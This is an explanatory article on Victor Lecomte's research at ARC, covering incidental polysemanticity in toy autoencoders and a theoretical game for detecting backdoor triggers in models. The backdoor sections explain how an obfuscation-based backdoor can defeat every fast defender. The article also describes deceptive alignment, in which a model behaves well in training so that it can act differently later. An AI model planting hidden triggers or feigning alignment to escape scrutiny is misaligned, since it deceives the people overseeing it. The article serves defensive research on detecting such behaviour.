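# Victor Lecomte's research on backdoors, heuristic arguments and neural networks

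## Lecomte's background and an early study of neurons that respond to several features

Victor Lecomte is a theoretical computer scientist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Lecomte's website lists an undergraduate degree from UCLouvain in Belgium and a master's in the theory group at Columbia University. Lecomte then finished a PhD at Stanford under Li-Yang Tan in 2025.

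Most of Lecomte's early work was in computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires. Lecomte specialised in circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that no circuit below a certain size can compute a given function. Typical examples are a 2021 paper with Tan on DNFs (logical formulas built as an OR of ANDs) and a 2022 one with Tan and Prasanna Ramakrishnan on the majority function.

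Lecomte turned towards AI partway through the doctorate. A forum profile from those years records an interest in alignment and a visit to ARC in the summer of 2022. The site dates the change to 2023 and describes it as a reorientation "towards slightly more useful things", including some learning theory and algorithms. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, describes a move from complexity theory to safety research. ARC now lists Lecomte as a full-time researcher. The later joint work includes a paper on detecting hidden changes to a model and research on estimating a network's average output without running it. The study of neurons came before both, while Lecomte was still a student.

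### What ARC wants to explain

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers that feed into it and passes on one number, its activation. Training usually uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. During training, the network comes to represent features, which are properties of the input such as "contains a dog". Nobody picks these features by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

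This matters for safety because an ordinary training loss depends only on a model's outputs. In a possible failure called deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. Its loss could be as low as that of a model with no such plan. Barez and colleagues judge that standard behavioural safety measures, such as adversarial testing and training on human feedback, are not robust to this failure.

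ARC therefore looks for mechanistic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour by reasoning from its internal structure. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, researchers can't conclude from a low loss on 100 random inputs that the average loss is low. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Researchers would find mechanistic explanations of what a model does in training, use them to predict how it will act elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss.

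A neuron is polysemantic if it represents two or more unrelated features, and monosemantic if it represents only one. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates both for images of cats and for images of cars. If every neuron were monosemantic, the review observes, understanding a network would only require characterizing its neurons and their connections. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, which makes the networks harder to explain one neuron at a time.

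### Too little room, or bad luck

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a layer has too few dimensions for its features. A layer of $m$ neurons has $m$ dimensions, so it holds at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input, because overlapping features then seldom appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and suggests that this may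 be an efficient way to encode features when space is limited rather than a failure of training.

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, a forum post they labelled a preliminary report, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can have many polysemantic neurons even when it is wide enough that superposition alone would produce none. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) expanded the post into a six-author workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* Both versions present the new cause as an addition to superposition. Lecomte proposed the project, led the theory and wrote most of the post. Kushal Thaman and Trevor Chow ran the experiments that counted polysemantic neurons, with Lecomte and Rylan Schaeffer as mentors.

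At the start of training the weights are random, so some neuron will happen to correlate very slightly with the presence of a dog. Gradient descent amplifies that correlation. If something in the training also favours sparse activations, the neuron with the strongest initial correlation becomes the only one to represent "dog". If the same neuron also happens to have the strongest initial correlation with "airplane", it may end up representing both, even though the task doesn't require it and thousands of other neurons may be idle. Lecomte and his coauthors call this incidental polysemanticity.

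### The toy network

To study this, they used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, because it is about the simplest network in which this could happen. It has $n$ input features, one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and $n$ outputs, with $m \geq n$ so that every feature could have its own neuron. The training data consist of $n$ inputs $e_1, \dots, e_n$, where only feature $i$ is on in $e_i$.

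A single table of weights $W$ serves both to encode the input and to decode it. Row $W_i$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one per hidden neuron, and is the encoding of feature $i$. For an input $x$ the output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W W^{\top} x),$$

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. When feature $i$ is on, the hidden layer holds exactly $W_i$, and output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i)$. A perfect reproduction therefore needs two things. Each encoding must have length 1, so that output $i$ comes out as 1. And for every other feature $j$, the product $W_i \cdot W_j$ must be zero *or negative*, since the ReLU turns a negative number into the zero that the task demands.

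Two features can share a neuron if their weights have opposite signs, because the product of the weights is then negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. One perfect solution assigns feature 1 to neuron 1, feature 2 to neuron 2 and so on. Another assigns both features 1 and 2 to neuron 1, with a weight of $+1$ for feature 1 and $-1$ for feature 2. When feature 2 is on, neuron 1 has activation $-1$, so output 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and output 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((-1)(-1)) = 1$, both of which are correct. Three features can't share a neuron in this way, because two of the three weights would have the same sign and their product would be positive. Both solutions have the same loss, so once training has arrived at a shared neuron, separating the pair would not reduce the loss.

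The loss itself is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1 \Big].$$

The first term penalizes encodings whose length differs from 1. The middle term penalizes pairs of encodings that point in similar directions, which the post calls interference. The last term is L1 regularization, where $\lVert W_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $W_i$ and the small constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Gradient descent turns each term into a force on the weights.

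### How one neuron wins

Leave interference aside for a moment. As long as an encoding is shorter than 1, the length term pushes each of its weights away from zero *in proportion to the weight's size*, with strength $(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}|$ for the weight on neuron $k$. (The post drops a constant factor of 4 here.) L1 regularization pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength $\lambda$, however big or small the weight is. The two balance at the threshold

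$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2}.$$

Weights above $\theta$ grow and weights below it shrink. For example, if $\lambda = 0.01$ and the squared length is 0.9, then $\theta$ is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of $0.03 - 0.01 = 0.02$, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks to zero. Because larger weights grow faster, the gaps between the surviving weights keep widening.

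The threshold $\theta$ also rises as weights fall to zero, because the encoding's length gets closer to 1 and the denominator shrinks. The post's approximations put $\theta$ at about $1/\sqrt{m'}$ when $m'$ weights are left, which is also the typical size of those weights. The threshold therefore stays close to the average remaining weight, and below-average weights keep falling to zero until one neuron remains.

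*Incidental polysemanticity* also derives the timing of this process. Up to constant factors, little changes until time $1/(\lambda\sqrt{m})$; after that, the number of surviving weights falls as $1/(\lambda t)^2$, reaching one at around $t = 1/\lambda$. The paper's simulation used 100,000 neurons and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, for which the formula predicts that the thinning begins at about step 300 and finishes at about step 100,000.

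All this concerns one feature on its own. Interference between features starts out weak because the encodings are random and their products are small. By the post's estimate, the length term initially outweighs interference as long as there are at least as many neurons as features. Interference matters later, when two sparse encodings $W_i$ and $W_j$ share a single neuron $k$, and its effect then depends on the signs of their weights at $k$.

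If the two weights have the same sign, their product is positive, so the penalty applies and both weights shrink. The smaller one shrinks faster. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the larger shrinks at a relative rate of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the smaller at $0.6^2 = 0.36$. One or both soon reach zero, and another neuron then has to represent any feature whose weight is gone. The post calls this a malign collision. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU clips the negative product to zero, so the penalty doesn't push on either weight. This is a benign collision, the kind that leaves a polysemantic neuron.

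### Counting the shared neurons

The expected number of shared neurons now takes one line. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. By symmetry, the chance that the largest weights of a given pair sit on the same neuron is $1/m$, and the chance that those weights have opposite signs is one half. Hence

$$\text{expected polysemantic neurons} \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

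For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives $65{,}536 / 1{,}024 = 64$, so a quarter of the neurons would be polysemantic even though there are enough for each feature to have its own. Each doubling of the layer halves the number of polysemantic neurons, so the formula predicts 16 at 1,024 neurons and still predicts 4 at 4,096, when there are 16 neurons for every feature.

The experiments covered just this range, with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden neurons. The authors report that the count followed the $n^2/m$ trend and that the constant of one quarter was fairly accurate. Lecomte added, in reply to a reader, that the weights in these runs all ended up at 0 or close to $1$ or $-1$, so the networks had settled into the pattern the argument assumes, in which each feature is represented by a single neuron.

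The case for the formula rests largely on that agreement, because the formula has not been proved. The authors have strong guarantees for how a single encoding thins out without interference, but they say they could not make confident theoretical claims about all three forces acting together. In particular, they could not predict how often the weight that starts out largest stays largest to the end, since a malign collision can make it fall behind another weight.

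Adding neurons until there are as many neurons as features can eliminate superposition, though this requires a much larger layer. The formula implies that incidental sharing only disappears when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. For a million features, $n^2/4m$ falls to one at 250 billion neurons in the layer, which is too many to be practical.

The post suggests changing the training instead. One would duplicate a neuron that represents two features, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same input as before, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and train for a few more steps. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. The authors proposed this as an idea to try and did not report testing it.

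### Two objections from a reader

A commenter on the post raised the most serious doubt about the result, suspecting that it depends heavily on the training data. In the toy network, no input contains two features at once. The commenter proposed turning each feature on independently with some reasonable probability, so that two features would sometimes appear together, and predicted that polysemanticity would then fall very significantly, probably to zero if features were common enough and training long enough.

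Sharing a neuron can cause errors when two features are active at once. Suppose features 1 and 2 share neuron 1 with weights $+1$ and $-1$. When both are on, their contributions cancel, the neuron's activation is 0, and the output shows neither feature, even though the same arrangement causes no errors on the toy data.

Lecomte agreed that the result was sensitive to the assumption but defended it as fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features co-occur only very rarely, so the winner-take-all process should dominate most of the time. The commenter found this plausible but still wanted the model to have an adjustable parameter for how often features co-occur. The commenter seems right to want this. Dogs and airplanes rarely appear in the same photograph, but the disagreement is about how often two features that share a neuron must co-occur before training separates them. Neither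 of them knew that frequency, and Lecomte agreed that it would be good to test.

The same reader also asked what the L1 regularization was for. Benign collisions carry no penalty with or without it, the reader argued, so removing it should make every neuron highly polysemantic, more so than in the post. Lecomte answered that this would be true in a sense, since every neuron would have some nonzero weight for every feature, but that "polysemantic" would no longer mean anything. Without the L1 term, one can rotate the whole hidden space without changing the loss, so no set of axes is special, including the neurons' own, and only the angles between encodings are meaningful. L1 regularization breaks this symmetry because the sum of absolute values changes under rotation and is smallest when an encoding lies along a single axis. It makes sense to ask how many features a particular neuron represents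 only once the symmetry is broken. The reader accepted this explanation.

It leaves a gap between the toy and real networks all the same. As the post concedes, developers don't commonly use L1 regularization of this kind, and it is not the main reason why individual neurons are meaningful units in modern networks. The 2024 paper narrows the gap somewhat: Lecomte and colleagues report there that neural noise, meaning random disturbance of the activations, can also give rise to incidental polysemanticity. (The 2024 review of interpretability lists a related suggestion, that noise from training methods such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random, leads to redundant representations.)

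### Where the result stands in 2026

Later work has mostly taken the finding as a reason to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which people had often conflated. Shi and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey of superposition, give incidental polysemanticity its own section and treat it as a separate mechanism that researchers have demonstrated in stylized settings. They define superposition by the directions of features rather than by what single neurons respond to, since even perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites Lecomte and colleagues for the point that polysemanticity can arise even when a network isn't short of capacity, and adds that some neurons may look as if they respond to several concepts because the inputs share a word that has several senses.

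The causes are harder to tell apart in a trained network than in theory. In the survey's example of superposition, two sparse features are stored in a single dimension, and a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly. Lecomte's toy network also ends up with two features on one axis and a ReLU to separate them, even though other neurons are idle. The 2023 post raised the questions of whether the cause can be identified from the trained weights alone or only with a record of the training, and whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental. The toy experiments cannot settle either question, and the 2024 paper ended with a call to measure how much performance a network would lose by avoiding polysemantic neurons.

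## A game for detecting backdoors and its link to learning

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that alters its behaviour on a secret input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. The company could then sell this trick to applicants.

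In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu asked when a defender can catch such a trigger. They did the work at ARC, which uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment.

### Checking an input instead of a model

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that inspecting a finished model before use can fail to reveal a backdoor. They planted backdoors in certain simple kinds of model so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test could distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

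Christiano and colleagues therefore asked the defender instead to decide, while the model is running, whether a particular input is a trigger. This kind of detection is enough if the attacker only gets one chance to modify the model. The 2022 paper also contains a runtime defence, which adds random noise to the input. However, the defender needs to know roughly how far the attacker's changes move an input, and an attacker who knows the noise can plan around it. The ARC paper makes no assumption of that kind.

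### The rules

The game uses a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, each of which takes a string of $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1. (Real models have richer outputs, but as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out, one can read them one bit at a time.) A small number $\varepsilon$, the tolerance, limits how much the backdoor may change. The moves are:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
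2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker looks at $x^*$ and picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender should accept the first pair and reject the second.

The backdoored function is $\varepsilon$-valid if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

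The function $f^*$ must agree with the original on nearly all inputs and disagree with it on the trigger. An attacker whose $f^*$ fails either condition loses automatically.

The defender gets a complete description of one function and never sees the other. It can also draw random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ and look up the given function's outputs on them. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some detection method wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker, compared with the probability of $1/2$ achieved by guessing.

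### Why chance has to draw the trigger, and when

The order of the moves matters a great deal. Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform and the class contains only "spike" functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. With $n = 20$, there are about a million inputs and as many functions.

Now suppose the attacker sees the trigger *before* choosing the original function. The attacker takes $f$ to be the spike at $x^*$ and $f^*$ to be a spike at some other random place. These functions differ on only two inputs in a million, and one of the two is the trigger, so $f^*$ is valid for any reasonable tolerance. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender receives a spike at a random place and an unrelated random input, so no method can beat guessing. The attacker has started with a function that already had a backdoor and removed it. Letting the attacker choose the trigger would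 be no better for the defender, because the attacker could draw one at random and do the same.

The trick fails under the actual rules because the attacker has to choose a spike before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn. The trigger almost certainly lands somewhere else, where $f$ outputs 0. A valid $f^*$ must output 1 there, so it can only be the spike at $x^*$. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, which causes a false alarm on about one in a million honest inputs.

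The trigger also can't be drawn any later. If the attacker had to fix both functions first, a random trigger would land on a point of disagreement with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the attacker would nearly always lose. Christiano and colleagues describe their choice of timing as the assumption that breaks the symmetry between the two functions and makes the game interesting.

### The best possible defence

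How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class *shatters*. A class shatters a set if its functions can produce every possible labelling of it.

The class of functions that output 1 inside some interval of numbers and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. On the inputs 3 and 7, these functions can produce all four labellings, since an interval can contain both numbers, either one, or neither. On 3, 7 and 9, they can't produce the labelling 1, 0, 1, because any interval that contains 3 and 9 also contains 7. The same argument applies to any three numbers. The spike functions have VC dimension 1, since none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

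Theorem 4.1 of the ARC paper concerns a defender with unlimited computing time. The highest confidence such a defender can reach is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \cdot \varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The full proof gives explicit constants. For a class of VC dimension $d$, some defence wins at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ of games, and no defence can guarantee more than $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, except that guessing always secures one half. Defence is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$, and hopeless when $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/(d-1)$.

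ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters, the guarantee only covers backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. But bounds based on VC dimension are known to be very pessimistic for neural networks. Since the defence works by learning, it should do better than the theorem guarantees wherever learning does better than these bounds imply.

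The defender predicts what the original function would have output on the given input, and rejects the input if the actual output is different. The defender doesn't have the original function, but even a backdoored function agrees with it almost everywhere, so the defender can train a predictor on random inputs and the outputs of the function it was given. A classical method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth learns from $m - 1$ examples and errs on a new random input with probability at most $d/m$.

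More examples make the predictor more accurate but also raise the risk of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. A single such example might make the prediction wrong. To balance accuracy against this risk, the defender sets $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, repeats the procedure with fresh examples, and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. Each predictor trains on 2,000 examples, and the chance that these include a point of disagreement is at most $2{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 20\%$. Each predictor also has at most a $10/2{,}001$ chance, or about 0.5%, of erring on a random input.

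When the input is a trigger, the vote can only go wrong if at least a quarter of the predictors encountered a point of disagreement, or at least a quarter erred for ordinary reasons. Adding predictors makes the first case unlikely. The expected share that encounter a disagreement is at most 20%, and the chance that this share reaches 25% among $r$ predictors is at most $e^{-r/200}$, which is less than one in 20,000 for 2,000 predictors. Adding predictors helps less with ordinary errors, since some inputs may be hard for nearly every predictor. But if the average error is 0.5%, at most 2% of inputs can mislead a quarter of the predictors. When the function has no backdoor, a false alarm requires at least half of them to err, which can happen on at most 1% of inputs. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

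This argument also depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of the 2% of inputs that the predictors get wrong.

The voting argument comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, the attacker replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples to cause an error on one chosen test input, and the best achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times $\eta$. Christiano and colleagues adapted the argument to an attacker who can pick any function in the class. They also proved nearly the same bound for a defence that involves no training, in which the defender samples a random function close to the given one and compares their outputs.

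To show that no defence can do much better, they let the attacker use a shattered set. With the same numbers, the attacker takes ten shattered inputs and gives nine of them probability 0.0001 each and the tenth the remaining 0.9991. The original function outputs 0 on the tenth input and has random labels on the other nine. If the trigger is one of the nine, the attacker flips only that label. The class contains the resulting function because the set is shattered. Random labels with one flipped are still random, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of the nine in 0.09% of games, and the defender loses half of those on average, so no defence can win more than 99.955% of games. The best possible defence for these numbers wins between 98.5% and 99.955%.

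### From fast learning to fast defence

The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so the voting defence is impractical as it stands. The abilities of a fast defender depend on those of a fast learner.

The standard definition of learning here is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares the learner to a child whose parent says whether each picture in a book shows a dog. The learner knows that the true rule $f$ belongs to some class, and receives random inputs from an unknown distribution with their correct labels. It must output a hypothesis $h$ that is approximately correct, meaning that $h$ and $f$ disagree on a random input with probability at most a chosen error. It only has to succeed with high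 probability, because the examples might be unrepresentative. A class is *efficiently* PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every rule in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in $n$ and in the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability.

Valiant showed that rules such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off" are learnable. The learner starts with every possible condition ("bit 1 is on", "bit 1 is off" and so on) and strikes out any that a positive example violates.

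Theorem 4.1 rules out defending any interesting class against every tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the corresponding definition for defence restricts $\varepsilon$. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method reaches any confidence $1 - \delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some threshold that shrinks only polynomially in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

By Corollary 5.2, every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the voting defence and replaces the slow predictor with the PAC learner. To win 99% of games, the defender runs the learner with its permitted error and failure probability both set to 1 in 1,200, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most 1 in 600. The defender then loses at most 0.5% of games to ordinary errors and, with 922 votes, at most another 0.5% to unlucky samples.

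For Valiant's rules on 20 bits, a standard bound gives about 35,000 examples per vote. To keep the risk that these examples include a disagreement below one fifth, $\varepsilon$ must be below roughly one in 175,000. The defence is fast, but it only covers backdoors rare enough that the learner usually misses them.

### Defence where learning fails

The converse is false because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. The proof of Theorem 5.3 uses a random oracle, an idealised table of random bits that any program can consult. The class contains $2^n$ functions, one for each $n$-bit key, and each function reads its outputs from its own part of the table.

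Two random functions on 20-bit inputs disagree on about half of the roughly one million inputs, while a tolerance of 0.0001 allows disagreement on only about a hundred. Roughly speaking, the attacker therefore has no valid backdoored function to choose, and a defender who accepts everything wins. Learning fails because a fast algorithm can output only a limited number of hypotheses, and most random functions disagree with every one of them on around half of all inputs.

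The defender wins this way without detecting anything, so Christiano and colleagues add a second class, in which each function is one of the random functions with its value overridden at a single point. With uniform inputs, the attacker can now always insert a backdoor by moving the override to the trigger and setting the wrong value there. The new function differs from the original on at most two inputs. But the override is visible in the function's description, so the defender can check whether the given input is the overridden point. The defender now detects a real backdoor faster than any PAC learner could learn the class, because the underlying random function is as hard to learn as before.

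"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" calls this example somewhat contrived and offers decision trees as a more natural class for which defence is faster than learning. The random functions are also impractical without an oracle. The theorem still holds if a random table fixed in advance replaces the oracle, but the table takes up exponential space, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently.

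Conjecture 5.4, if true, would remove that drawback. It states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), then some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The natural candidate replaces the random table with a pseudorandom function, which turns a short key into outputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. The obstacle is that two different keys might produce very similar functions, which would give the attacker a valid backdoor. The authors thought that adapting the proof "might not be too challenging", but the current version of their paper still lists it as a conjecture. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by December 2026.

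Even a proof would not give them a *natural* class that separates defence from learning. They suggest Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. No efficient algorithm can PAC learn these circuits if a certain number-theoretic problem is as hard as is commonly assumed. It is not known whether a fast defender can protect them.

### Different attackers, different results

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a concurrent paper on runtime defence, reverses the main assumption about what the attacker controls. In the ARC game, the attacker controls the distribution and the original function, and the input is drawn at random. In the concurrent paper, the attacker picks the input but has no control over the distribution or the true labels. This is closer to the bank's problem, where a dishonest applicant decides what to submit.

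They remove backdoors without detecting them, and compare this to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. For instance, when the true labels are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's outputs there to estimate the input's label. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so a model that is accurate on average is probably accurate at both, whatever the attacker did to the input.

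The 2024 work depends on the assumption that the true labels have a known simple form, such as a linear function or a polynomial, though they may be noisy. The ARC game has no noise but allows any class of functions. In the 2024 work, the defender can only query the model, without reading its code, and some of the methods also use correctly labelled examples, which the ARC defender never gets. The defender's answer only has to be accurate on average and not depend on whether the model had a backdoor, whereas the ARC defender has to work out exactly what the original function would have output.

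*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can only install a backdoor through the labels of training data. Kaneko proves that any training procedure that installs a trigger-recognition rule in this way is a learner for that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and recover the rule, and an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

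In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one rule for triggers depended on a single secret position in a sequence of 16 numbers. With this rule, the attacker's models learned to tell triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule instead mixed all 16 positions using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

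Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to obtain in practice and which the ARC game doesn't provide. The ARC attacker is also stronger, because it writes the backdoored function directly instead of training it. If the function class is rich enough to hide how a function works, an attacker with the right cryptographic tools can use this freedom to defeat every polynomial-time defender.

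## Obfuscated backdoors, detection by mechanism and ARC's plans for anomaly detection

The attacker's main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that its outputs stay the same but its workings are hard to understand. Programmers have long done this informally by shuffling the logic of their code, often to stop people from modifying games, but others regularly undo it. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, compares these informal methods to the Caesar cipher. Cryptographers want an obfuscator that they can prove is secure.

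An ideal obfuscator would reveal nothing about a program beyond what someone could learn by running it on chosen inputs. A 2001 result rules this out, because anyone who has the code can always do something more with it, such as feed the program its own code.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker guarantee. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, such as one that computes $x + x$ and one that computes $2x$, an efficient observer who receives the obfuscated form of one can't tell which program it came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

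The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function that is *puncturable*, meaning that the owner of the secret key $K$ can pick an input $x^*$ and make a punctured key that gives the right output on every other input. The output at $x^*$ looks like a random bit to someone who holds only the punctured key.

The standard construction needs only a one-way function. It treats the inputs as the leaves of a binary tree, with the key as a random seed at the root. A pseudorandom generator turns each seed into two new ones, one for each branch below it. With three-bit inputs, the tree has eight leaves. To puncture the key at 101, the owner shares only the seeds for branch 0, branch 11 and leaf 100. These are enough to compute the other seven leaves, and none of them leads to 101.

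### A trigger that no fast defender can recognise

Theorem 5.5 of the backdoor paper (Theorem 5.2 in ARC's post about it) shows that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and ARC describes them as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

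Christiano and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the attack. The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, picks a random key $K$, and takes $f$ to be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with that key. After the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key there and writes a second program. This program computes the function with the punctured key on every input except $x^*$, where it outputs a stored bit, the opposite of $f(x^*)$. The obfuscated form of this program is $f^*$.

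The two functions disagree on one input out of $2^n$, so no backdoor could be rarer. To show that a fast defender still can't do noticeably better than guessing, the proof introduces a third program, $\tilde f$. The attacker would build it exactly like $f^*$, except that the stored bit is correct. The argument is then a chain:

$$(f, x) \approx (f, x^*) \approx (\tilde f, x^*) \approx (f^*, x^*),$$

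where $\approx$ means that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two pairs apart.

1. The first two pairs have exactly the same distribution, because the attacker fixed $f$ before chance drew the trigger, and $x$ and $x^*$ are both uniformly random.
2. $f$ and $\tilde f$ give the same output on every input, so the obfuscator hides which one the defender has.
3. $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a detector could tell them apart. Then someone with the punctured key and a candidate bit could put the bit into the program, obfuscate it, run the detector, and learn something about whether the bit was correct. Puncturing rules this out.

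The two ends of the chain are the two possible cases in the game, and a coin flip decides which one occurs. A defender who could tell these two cases apart could also tell apart at least one pair of neighbours in the chain.

The defender loses here because it lacks computing time. If every function in a class can be described in $R$ bits, the class has VC dimension at most $R$. For circuits with 100 input bits and million-bit descriptions, Theorem 4.1 therefore implies that a defender with unlimited time could lose fewer than one game in $10^{22}$ to this attacker.

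Nobody could carry out the attack today. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026), the mainstream obfuscation protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO is far faster, but it relies on much less tested assumptions and is still infeasible. The theorem still means that a fast detector with a guarantee must either cover only some circuits or have more information than the finished circuit.

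### Checking the depth of a leaf

Some narrower classes have defences that need very little computation. A decision tree starts at a root, tests one input bit at each branching point, and goes left or right depending on the bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output 0 or 1. The size of the tree is its number of leaves, and the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits tested on the way to it.

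Christiano and colleagues' defence checks only the depth of the leaf that the input reaches, and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep. Theorem 6.1 proves that this works for trees of polynomial size when all inputs are equally likely. The defender draws no random examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, and the defender rejects at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$, because $d$ bits must have specific values. The chance that it reaches any leaf at depth 20 or more, causing a false alarm, is therefore at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%.

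Now take a trigger that reaches a leaf at depth $d$ in the original tree and one at depth $d^*$ in the backdoored tree. An input that agrees with the trigger on all the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves. There are at most $d + d^*$ such bits, so at least a fraction $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of all inputs reach both. The trees disagree on every one of them, because the two leaves hold different outputs. A valid backdoor thus requires

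$$2^{-(d+d^*)} \leq 2^{-40}, \quad \text{so} \quad d + d^* \geq 40.$$

The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the random trigger, so the original leaf is at depth 19 or less with probability at least 99.9%. In that case, the backdoored leaf is at depth 21 or more, and the defender rejects. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender loses at most about 0.1% of the time.

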